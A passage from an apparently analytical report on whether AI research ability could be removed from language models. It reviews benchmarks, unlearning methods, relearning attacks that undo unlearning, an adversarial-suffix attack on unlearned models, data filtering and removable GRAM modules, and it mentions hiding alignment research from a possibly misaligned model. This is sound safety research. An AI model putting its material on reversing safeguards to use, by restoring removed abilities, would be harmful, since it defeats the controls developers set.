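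Data from inside the companies also suggest that models look more capable on tidy tasks than they are in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real research is that much messier than the tests, coding scores may predict performance in real research less well than they predict scores on research benchmarks.

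The winning strategies in TasteVal were also modest. A language model sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty and found recipes from the literature, combinations of known parts and some modified parts, but no newly invented components. The experts didn't invent any components either, and 72% of their submissions combined known parts. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well models or people come up with rare new ideas. The models were also weak at accounting for chance variation, which good researchers train themselves to do. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

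*rTaste* (2026) divided the work similarly but left more of the planning to the model. The model proposed five cheap experiments, a separate agent attempted all of them, and three language models audited the results. On average, about three of the five proposals from the four larger models met the standard, compared with about one from the two smaller models, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Small models are cheap to run and often adequate for routine programming. If reducing a model's size weakens its research judgement more than its coding skill, offering outsiders only a small model would crudely separate the two, but it would also deny them the larger model's ability on hard software problems.

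### One general factor

Factor analysis takes a table of models' scores on many tests and searches for a few hidden quantities that reproduce most of the scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used a closely related method, principal component analysis, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. The first component, to which every test contributed, explained about 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming.

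Programming therefore appeared partly distinct, but only as a small remainder after accounting for general ability, and the study had just one main programming test. It had no test of AI research, so it could not have found a research factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a similar pattern in newer models. Beyond general capability, the clearest difference was that Anthropic's models tended to do well at long tasks with tools and less well at vision and mathematics. Because this difference depends on the developer, it probably reflects what each company trained for more than any natural division between abilities.

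Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which assumes a single factor from the start. Its basic formula is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark distinguishes strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Each model gets only one value of C, so the index can't contain a separate factor for coding or research. A distinct research ability would appear as models that do consistently better or worse on research tests than their index predicts.

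Jaffe and Sherburn made that comparison for TasteVal and found that two straight lines, which meet at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, explain 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the compute multiplier. But two lines plotted against release date explain 96%. Almost everything about language models improved between 2023 and 2026, so any two abilities will look closely linked over that period. A better test would compare models released in the same month.

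The line bends at GPT-5.2. Before that model, a ten-point rise on the index went with a 1.6-fold rise in the compute multiplier, and afterwards with a 4.5-fold rise. If research judgement were just general capability, the rate should have stayed about the same. But the change could come from how the test is scored. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of processor time, and that measure has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant bend.

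### Why correlation can't settle it

Suppose that a model's coding score is g + c and its research score is g + r. Here g is whatever makes a model good at everything, and c and r are independent strengths in coding and research. If c and r vary equally between models, the correlation between the two scores is

Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(c)).

If g has nine times the variance of c, the correlation is 0.9, regardless of how the model stores the two abilities. Here g may stand for the size of the training budget, which increases two separate bodies of knowledge, or for a single set of reasoning skills on which both abilities depend. The benchmark table would look the same in both cases, but removing research ability would be feasible in the first and would damage coding in the second. The first case is like countries with more doctors per person tending to have more engineers because both professions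 cost money to train, even though closing a medical school doesn't affect engineers' skills.

To tell the cases apart, someone has to change the weights of one model and measure both abilities afterwards, as unlearning experiments do.

A gap between coding and research scores is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. A model that codes well but judges research badly may have been trained more on coding. It could still have most of the knowledge that research requires, and further training might quickly bring out the ability.

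Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments well, and that this skill may be improving as a by-product of general progress. If so, a developer could not keep research judgement out of its next model just by not training for it.

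## Unlearning experiments: removing an ability from a trained model

Researchers have used unlearning to remove knowledge useful for biological attacks, the text of particular source files and, in one case, almost all of a model's ability to program. No published study appears to have tried to unlearn AI research, so the evidence on whether it could be removed comes from other subjects.

### How the methods work

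Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts text. Unlearning works the same way with a different loss. At each step, the researcher takes a few examples from the forget set and usually a few from the retain set, computes the loss on them, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. After many steps, the researcher tests the model on new questions.

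Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. If p is the probability that the model gives to an unwanted answer, ordinary training minimises −log p, and gradient ascent minimises

log p.

This loss has no lowest value. Reducing p from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the loss by 4.6, and reducing p further to 1 in 100,000 lowers it by another 4.6. Training therefore keeps reducing p long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods notoriously unstable at scale and warn that they often damage unrelated abilities.

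Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares p with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, and minimises

−log σ(−β × log(p / p₀)),

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The push weakens as p falls. Suppose β is 0.1 and each token in a 50-token answer has become about seven times less likely. The push is then only about 1/11,000 as strong as it was at the start. The model can still deteriorate, but much more slowly.

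Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on its activations, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. Let h(x) be the activations that the changing model produces at one chosen layer when it reads a text x, and let h₀(x) be those of the original model. RMU minimises

average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

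where x_f is a text from the forget set and x_r one from the retain set. The double bars measure distance. The direction u is random and stays fixed throughout, c determines how far along it the activations should go, and α is the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations for every forget text towards the same meaningless point, so that the later layers have little to work with. The second keeps the activations for retain texts close to what they were.

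*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) finds that RMU can make a model forget effectively when c is larger than the usual length of the activations, and proposes a version that scales c to each forget text.

To specify what to remove, RMU needs only texts about the unwanted subject, not a list of questions and forbidden answers. That would make it convenient for removing AI research ability, since there are plenty of papers and code to use. But the second term of RMU's loss function protects only the abilities represented in the retain set.

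### Hazardous knowledge and its neighbours

The best-known test, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), concerns weapons. It uses multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The conference version has 3,668 questions and uses RMU. Another version has 4,157 questions and uses CUT, a close relative that replaces RMU's random direction with a meaningful one. The researchers find this direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at penetration testing" from those for "You are a novice at penetration testing", and they do the same for other topics.

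The biology forget set consisted of research papers. The cybersecurity forget set came from searching the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass". A language model rated each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive cybersecurity content, and only those that scored at least 9 were kept. The retain set was general text from Wikipedia.

They removed both subjects together from two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, which have 7 billion and 34 billion weights. Scores on the hazardous questions fell almost to the level of guessing. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Zephyr fell only from 58.5% to 57.0% and Yi from 72.9% to 69.0%. In separate runs that removed law, economics and physics from Zephyr, scores fell much more in some neighbouring subjects than on the exam as a whole.

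| Removed subject | Model | Score on removed subject | Neighbouring subject | Score on neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Zephyr-7B | 42.9% → 24.9% | Computer security | 63% → 50% |
| Cyberattacks | Yi-34B | 45.8% → 29.2% | Computer security | 84% → 46% |
| Cyberattacks | Yi-34B | 45.8% → 29.2% | College computer science | 67% → 52% |
| Hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | Virology | 52.4% → 22.9% |
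| Hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | College biology | 65.3% → 64.6% |
| Law | Zephyr-7B | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% |
| Economics | Zephyr-7B | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% |
| Physics | Zephyr-7B | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% |

Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost its knowledge of virology, which is closer to the forget set. Removing physics seems not to have harmed its mathematics, but Zephyr had little mathematical ability to lose, since it had scored only about 10 points above guessing. AI research and general programming are probably related more like cyberattacks and computer security than like physics and mathematics, because AI researchers and other programmers use the same languages and many of the same tools.

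Yi, the larger model, lost more in computer security than Zephyr did. The difference may come from the settings, because the researchers set α to 5,000 for Zephyr and 7 for Yi. It would be worrying if larger models lost more because of their size.

A retain set closer to the forget set might have preserved the model's knowledge of computer security. Li and colleagues had collected one, with passages on databases, operating systems and web development. They found that CUT worked better with Wikipedia text, because a retain set too similar to the forget set taught the model the unwanted material again. This problem would be severe for a developer removing AI research ability. To keep the model useful to the hospital that adapts a small language model, the developer would have to include programs that train language models in the retain set.

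Many new methods have appeared since 2024, but progress on this test has been modest. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, compared several on Zephyr-7B, using only the cybersecurity questions. They took the RMU result from a published model and ran the other methods themselves.

| Method | Cyberattack questions (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
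|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 26.2% | 48.6% |
| NPO | 33.1% | 53.1% |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 28.9% | 52.6% |
| SimNPO with Tang and Khanna's addition | 26.0% | 52.2% |

Their best method scored 0.674 on a measure that combines forgetting with retained ability, while RMU scored 0.677. The comparison also includes only the overall MMLU result, which can hide large losses in subjects close to the one removed.

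Tang and Khanna added a term to the loss that pushes activations for forget texts away from those for retain texts. It reduces entanglement, which they measure by dividing the spread within the two groups by the distance between them. To check whether separation itself makes unlearning easier, they first trained a model with only this term and a retain term, then applied ordinary SimNPO. The combined score was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total training.

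This is some of the most direct evidence that entanglement makes unlearning difficult and that a developer can reduce the entanglement. However, besides separating the two groups, the first stage had already made the unwanted text harder to extract. The forget set also consisted of facts about invented authors, which a model needs for nothing else, whereas knowing how to find a fault in a training program is useful for many other tasks.

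### Removing programming altogether

In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the whole skill of programming from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, while keeping its ability to solve school mathematics problems.

The researchers first searched for instructions that made the model write varied, correct answers to short Python problems. The resulting 1,009 programs became the forget set. The researchers then trained a small add-on to the weights that made the model better at writing such programs, and subtracted it from the model. A second add-on, trained on mathematics problems, restored some of what the subtraction had damaged. Finally, they did one more subtraction.

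The model's score on MBPP, a test of basic Python problems, fell from 69.3% to 0.3%, and its score on a version with stricter checks fell from 56.6% to zero. Its mathematics score also fell, from 74.4% to 65.1%, a drop of about five times the standard error of the difference. This happened even though the researchers had found that the add-ons for forgetting and retaining changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. In the same experiment, RMU reduced the MBPP score only to 20.6% but left the mathematics score unchanged.

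So programming and school mathematics are at least partly separable in this model. But the experiment removed all programming ability rather than one branch of it. A restriction on AI research is supposed to leave other customers unaffected, and a model that can't write a basic Python function is useless to them.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, suppressed skills without further training. They found that requests calling for the same skill, such as Python programming, produce activations that lie close together. They drew a box around that region and had the model abstain when a request's activations fell inside it. For most of the skills they tested, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80%, while performance elsewhere fell by less than 10%. This is closer to blocking requests inside the model than to removing knowledge.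 The method would work for AI research only if requests about it produced activations separate from those for other programming, which the experiment didn't test.

A collapse in a model's coding score also doesn't always show what the model has lost. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) removed coding ability by deleting selected neurons, but it leaves open whether the model lost knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle prompts in the usual format of coding questions. If it lost only the ability to handle that format, a user might recover much of the skill by asking in a different one.

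### Removing particular code

Other researchers want a model to forget certain programs but still write new ones. They may want this because the programs are copyrighted, contain a security flaw or call a library function that no longer works.

In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained CodeLlama-7B on 100 source files to make sure it had memorised them, then tried to make it forget them using existing methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. The methods scored about 90% on the measure of forgetting, but the model lost more than 60% of its general coding ability. It refused to write code, repeated line breaks or produced programs with invalid syntax. Slight damage to a model can harm its code more than its prose, because a single misplaced bracket can stop a program from running.

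The paper's own method, PROD, changes the model's predictions more carefully than gradient ascent does. Suppose the model gives the next token in a file to be forgotten a probability of 60%, and two alternatives 30% and 10%. PROD sets the first to zero and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. It also discards very unlikely alternatives, then trains the model to match the new probabilities. The model therefore learns what to write in place of the forbidden token, while gradient ascent only teaches it to avoid that token.

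PROD preserved more coding ability than the older methods at a similar level of forgetting. But the damage to coding ability tended to grow with the length of the code to be forgotten, and was greatest for whole files. A forget set for AI research would contain far more than 100 files.

*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model writes, a detector at one layer measures how closely the activations resemble those for the target code. If the resemblance passes a threshold, UNBIND shifts the activations in a direction that makes the target code less likely, much as a steering vector would. In tests on two models, this reduced a measure of overlap with the target code by 97% to 99%. The researchers could extract at least 50 consecutive tokens from between 188 and 262 of 300 targets before the intervention, and from at most two afterwards. The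 models solved at most two fewer problems on HumanEval+, a test of general programming, and at most six fewer on MBPP+.

These results are impressive, but the model can still write a different program that does the same job. Like a gate, UNBIND does not protect against someone who has the weights.

### Forgetting text and losing a skill

To forget a text, a model has to stop producing one sequence of tokens, which is known in advance and usually has many acceptable alternatives. Jiang and colleagues measure success by how little the model's output resembles the original, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself.

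A model that has lost a skill also fails on new problems, including ones that look quite different from the forget set. A model could forget every published program for training on several processors and still solve the earlier problem of the training job that stalled over one leftover batch. It would only need to read the code, count the batches and notice that one processor is waiting for the others. To prevent that, unlearning would have to damage the model's ability to follow what a program does, and the model would then also fail on a payroll system in which one process waits for another.

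Shan and colleagues describe a version of this problem even when the goal is only to stop a model from copying a particular file. The file shares patterns with other code, such as ways of ordering the steps in a program, so suppressing those patterns can make the model worse at writing other programs that use them. PROD and UNBIND limit this damage because they target an exact text, which a skill doesn't have.

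Some parts of AI research are closer to facts than to skills, such as which learning rate works for a network of a certain size, or how a particular laboratory arranges its training data. Unlearning could plausibly remove these facts with limited damage. But a user can supply them again by pasting in a paper or a manual, and a model that is still good at programming can use them.

### How large a coding test has to be

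A developer would want to show that unlearning had left general coding intact, and the usual tests are too small to detect a modest loss. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems. If a model solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / 164),

which is 3.9 percentage points when p is 45%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about √2 × 3.9, or 5.5 points.

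Tang and Khanna tested a model with 3 billion weights after it had unlearned the invented authors. It solved 45.1% of HumanEval (74 problems) with ordinary SimNPO and 41.5% (68 problems) with their addition. That gap, 3.7 points before rounding, is only 0.67 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it, as Tang and Khanna acknowledge. The difference would have had to be nearly 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Both models had also been through unlearning, so the comparison doesn't show how unlearning itself affected coding.

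To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of d, each model needs about

2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

problems. For a loss of 1 point from 45%, that is about 39,000 problems, or nearly 240 times as many as HumanEval has.

This calculation treats the two runs as independent, but a developer can do better by giving both models the same problems and counting only those on which their results differ. If the models differ on 10% of problems, about 7,800 problems are enough to detect a 1-point loss. The same approach might also help show whether the drop from 74 to 68 solved problems was due to chance, which can't be determined from the totals alone. If the second model failed on six problems that the first had solved and gained none, the loss would be unlikely to be chance, but if it failed on 14 and gained eight, chance would still be a good explanation.

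A 1-point drop in a model's average score can come from a much larger loss in one kind of work. If a twentieth of the problems involve machine-learning libraries and the model gets 20 points worse on only those, its average falls by 1 point. The hospital and the physicists would notice that loss, but it almost certainly would not show up on HumanEval. A developer should therefore run separate tests on the kinds of programming closest to the forget set, with thousands of problems in each if it wants to rule out small losses.

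Confirming that unlearning has removed an ability is much easier than detecting unintended losses. Xie and colleagues did not need a large test to see a fall from 69% to almost nothing. Small tests can therefore make a method look more selective than it is, because they show the intended loss but miss unintended ones.

### What further training brings back

The WMDP experiments also tested whether the lost knowledge was still accessible. Li, Pan and colleagues used an automated attack that searches for a string of odd text that will make the model answer a question when added to it. The attack succeeded on the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tried only one question from each subject, but the result suggests that unlearning can resist this kind of attack better than refusal training does.

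But when the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge from a related model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its performance recovered. Later studies have repeatedly found that small amounts of training can restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. Tang and Khanna fine-tuned their models on 40 of the 400 examples in the forget set. Within 32 steps, the model unlearned with SimNPO had recovered 53% of the probability it had lost on the forgotten answers.

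Fine-tuning can restore forgotten information even when the new examples don't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on questions with the same form as the forgotten ones, but about different people or things, restored the information, while questions about the same people in another form did not. An earlier benchmark had concluded that a shared topic mattered most, so the cause is still disputed. If form matters, unlearning may be especially easy to reverse for code, because programs for training neural networks look much like other Python programs. A company that fine-tuned an unlearned model on its own ordinary code might accidentally restore some of the missing ability.

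Unlearning may often hide knowledge without destroying it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks that represent logical clauses and are simple enough for researchers to find each clause in the weights. Erasing a clause changed the weights only slightly, and fine-tuning on unrelated clauses largely reversed that change. Large language models are far more complicated, but the same mechanism would explain why they recover unlearned abilities so quickly.

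Newer methods make recovery slower or less complete. Tang and Khanna's addition to SimNPO reduced average recovery during the attack by about a third, although models with and without it had recovered to a similar level by the 64th step. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares models that had unlearned equally well before the attack, which makes its comparison fairer than most. Its method left less knowledge recoverable on the WMDP questions.

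*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) updates each weight matrix in a way that accounts for its structure as a whole, whereas the usual methods adjust each number in it more or less separately. For every unlearning loss tested, models trained this way reproduced less of the forgotten text after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set than models trained with the usual methods. With NPO, the result stayed close to that of a model that had never trained on the forget set. This is encouraging, but the attack was limited, and the experiment measured recovery of text rather than of an ability.

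How much relearning matters depends on who controls the weights. Customers who can only send requests to a model can't fine-tune it unless the provider offers that service. If it does, Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that the provider could repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model. Neither protection applies if the weights are public or stolen. The people most interested in recovering AI research ability would be AI researchers, who routinely fine-tune models.

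### Building a forget set for AI research

The closest published experiment to removing AI research ability is probably *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), which tries to remove claims made in scientific papers. Many errors occurred on the same few papers whichever algorithm the researchers used, which suggests that the choice of papers and the wording of questions mattered more than the algorithm. Even complete success would not remove the ability to do research, because a model that had forgotten a claim about a training method could still help someone run the experiment and find the result again.

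A developer could build the forget set from papers and programs about training large models in the model's original training data, but many of these documents also teach ordinary machine learning. Researchers often avoid this problem by adding new knowledge to a model and then removing it, as Jiang and colleagues did with the 100 files. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out that this guarantees the model has seen the material but also changes what it originally knew. Recently added files may be easier to remove cleanly than knowledge the model acquired from millions of documents and uses in many other tasks.

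In Xie and colleagues' approach, the model writes its own forget set, so the developer would not have to collect documents. But the approach requires a way to score each answer's relevance. A computer can check answers to basic Python problems by running the programs, but someone would have to decide which answers count as frontier AI research, so the developer would need to define that category before starting.

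The forget set would also need updating as research advanced. Tang and Khanna removed news articles from one model in four successive rounds. With ordinary SimNPO, the model's score on the news it was supposed to keep fell by 37% between the first round and the fourth. With their addition to SimNPO, the score fell by only 3%, but the removals became less effective.

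## Pretraining experiments: leaving knowledge out or storing it in removable parts

A little further training often brings back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, so several groups have tried intervening during pretraining instead. One approach, data filtering, keeps unwanted documents out of the training text. The other trains on everything but directs what the model learns from those documents into a small set of weights that the developer can delete later. Nobody appears to have tried either approach on AI research. The experiments so far concern biology, medicine, the topics of children's stories and, in one case, a programming language.

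### Filtering the training data

A developer filters by classifying every document, dropping those on the target subject and training a new model on the rest. The training text may contain hundreds of millions of documents, so classifying each one has to take little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used two stages. A language model extracted a list of keywords from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a text search then approved every training document that contained fewer than two of the keywords. About nine in ten documents passed, and the rest went to a small classifier. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

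Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. When the models trained on filtered data rated each possible answer to a hazardous biology question separately, they did no better than chance. Their scores on common-sense reasoning, reading and the non-biology parts of MMLU did not noticeably fall. Anthropic also reported that filtering harmful documents reduced a model's harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading its abilities.

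The filtered models also resisted relearning far better than unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, and the models still had little of the missing knowledge. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the pretraining text, and the attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much, but they expect the attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training material, and note that the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. Someone restoring AI research ability wouldn't face that obstacle, because the papers and much of the code are free online.

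Filtering whole documents is imprecise. OpenAI selected English documents to train GPT-2, but the model still learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then either ignored the model's predictions of those tokens during training or replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

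Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. When trained with placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they dropped whole documents instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences. The WMDP experiments caused more collateral damage, as unlearning hazardous biology also removed most of a model's virology knowledge, but the models and subjects differ too much for a direct comparison.

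### Confining what a model learns

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to give its own staff or a vetted laboratory access to the full set must train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier.

In ordinary training, every document can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to limit which weights each document changes. The method multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the document's label, where 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. The developer can reserve some neurons for one subject, block that subject's updates to other weights, and delete the reserved neurons after training.

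The labels don't have to be complete. In one experiment, the researchers confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its activations. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although the researchers had routed only "California" to it. They call this absorption. Once the reserved part helps predict related text, less error remains for the other weights to correct, so they learn less about the subject.

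*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and measured how much knowledge ends up outside the removable weights. The team trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, using reserved weights to hold the Spanish, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering would have removed only the labelled Spanish, so the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

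They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than one trained on filtered articles. It needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, as many as a strictly filtered model, while a model whose biology had been removed with RMU needed only 50. Their method made training on general text about 5% less efficient.

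### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic, is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to every layer of the model, in one group, or module, for each restricted category. In the main experiments a module is about a tenth as wide as the ordinary block of neurons beside it.
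2. On general text, the general weights learn as usual. For a share of these batches the developer also switches on a random module, so that the model works with or without it.
3. On text from a restricted category, such as virology, the general weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, while the general weights stay frozen for some or all of these batches.
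4. After training, the developer deletes the module or leaves it in place for users it trusts.

If h is the input to a layer's neurons, their output with four modules is

E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h),

where E₀ is the general block, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run.

In the experiments in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights learned from about 30% of the restricted batches in the first setting and 50% in the second, although the paper describes them simply as frozen while a module learns.

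Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training run it took to predict a given kind of text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict that text equally well, and 0.5 means the tested model predicts it only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

The first setting used two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The models had 26 million weights.

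| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering, one model per configuration | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA, small add-ons trained onto a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely undid the unlearning. A ratio of 0.77 is still high for a removed topic because a model that has never read a story about aliens can predict most of one from the grammar and plot structure it shares with other stories.

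The researchers also varied how often the general weights learned from restricted text. When these weights never learned from it, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.90 for general stories. When they always did, the ratios were 0.89 and 0.97. So even with made-up stories, removing the topics more thoroughly also reduced general ability somewhat.

The second setting used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code. The four restricted categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp is rare enough to stand in for a specialised or private codebase. GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general, kept and removed subjects. LoRA did as well when only one add-on was active, but its add-ons interfered with each other when all four were active. GRAM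 performed as well on virology with all four modules on as with one. However, the main results average over only five of the 16 configurations.

The third setting repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with only virology kept. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and as models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size. The two largest sizes had only one run per method. In their post on the work, Roland and colleagues add that larger models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones. A frontier model without a module might therefore know more about the restricted subject than a small model that has it.

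The researchers acknowledge that they measured how well the models predict the next token, not whether they can do a task, and that they haven't tested GRAM at frontier scale. They don't know whether later training to follow instructions would preserve the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in Claude and isn't sure it ever will. Some abilities may overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate them, which is the main doubt about removing AI research ability.

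The Lisp result is the closest of these to removing a kind of programming, but it does little to resolve that doubt. Lisp looks different from other languages, and a file can be labeled by its language alone. AI research code can't be labeled this way because most of it is in Python, like much other code. The test also didn't measure whether a model that predicts Lisp badly still knows how to solve the same problem in another language.

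### Which documents to leave out

No experiment covers AI research, so the effect there can only be inferred. A forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, proposes the simplest version, which is to leave out the forums where people discuss AI alignment and the machine-learning papers on the main preprint server, so that a misaligned model wouldn't know how its developers train and test it. The post's guess is that this would remove about 80% of the relevant material, and it concedes that the removal might harm general reasoning and make the model less useful for alignment research. A commenter thought that dropping entire sites was too crude.

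The 80% seems optimistic for removing AI research assistance, because people also learn to train models from textbooks, library manuals, tutorials, questions on programming sites and other people's code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in few documents. The factual part of AI research fits that description better than skills such as debugging do.

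A developer could filter out only documents about training large language models. The hospital and the physicists would lose little, but the model would still learn how neural networks work, how to train them on several processors and how to compare two methods fairly. Filtering out everything on machine learning would remove much more of the research ability, but it would leave the hospital and the physicists without help. Even then, the model could probably fix the stalled training job, which requires little more than general debugging skill.

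The classifier would make mistakes in either case. The one that O'Brien and colleagues built for biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but according to Shilov and colleagues, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. AI research may be harder to identify than biology, which has a distinctive vocabulary, because words like "training", "model", "batch" and "gradient" also occur in a great deal of ordinary scientific and business code.

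### Machine-learning code in ordinary repositories

Much machine-learning code sits inside projects about something else. The hospital's repository might contain thousands of lines that handle patient records and twenty that fine-tune a model. None of these papers measures how common this is. GRAM's general training text contained 2.4 billion tokens of code. If 2% of that code trained or adjusted neural networks, it would amount to 48 million tokens, more than all the Lisp in the experiment.

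A document filter has to keep or drop a whole file. When a file mixes network-training code with code for patient records, keeping it teaches the model how to train networks, while dropping it also removes the patient-record code. Rathi and Radford's method could in principle skip only the twenty lines of training code. But whether a line is useful for AI research often depends on the code around it. For example, the line that repairs the stalled job discards the last item of a list, which a model will learn to do from many unrelated programs.

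GRAM might work better than filtering here, because its modules can absorb unlabelled data on their subjects. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data of a 400-million-weight model unlabelled, the compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. GRAM did slightly worse on general text (0.96 against 0.99). A module for AI research might absorb much of the unlabelled model-training code in ordinary repositories.

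There are two reasons for caution. First, the test removed a random half of the labels, whereas a classifier for AI research would mostly miss code embedded in ordinary projects, which is the code general programmers need. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question. Second, absorption also draws in related material, whether or not it is wanted. For California, it drew in Oregon and Sacramento. For AI research, it could draw in numerical programming and statistics, which would then be removed along with the module.

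### Who gets the module

Unlearning and filtering take an ability away from every customer. With GRAM, the developer could choose which topics go into the module and which customers may use it. The safety group could use the module after vetting, and so could the hospital, if it was willing to be vetted for a single fine-tuning job.

Modules might also help as the frontier moves. A developer could put each year's new training methods into a separate module and switch on the older modules for everybody as their methods became ordinary. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 modules on the children's stories, and the separation held, though it weakened slightly as the number grew. This result may not carry over to training methods, because later methods build on earlier ones far more than one story topic builds on another.

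A developer can delete the module before releasing a model's weights to the public, so people who download the model never get it. But anyone who steals the model from the developer's servers gets the module too, unless the developer stores it separately.

### Papers supplied in the prompt

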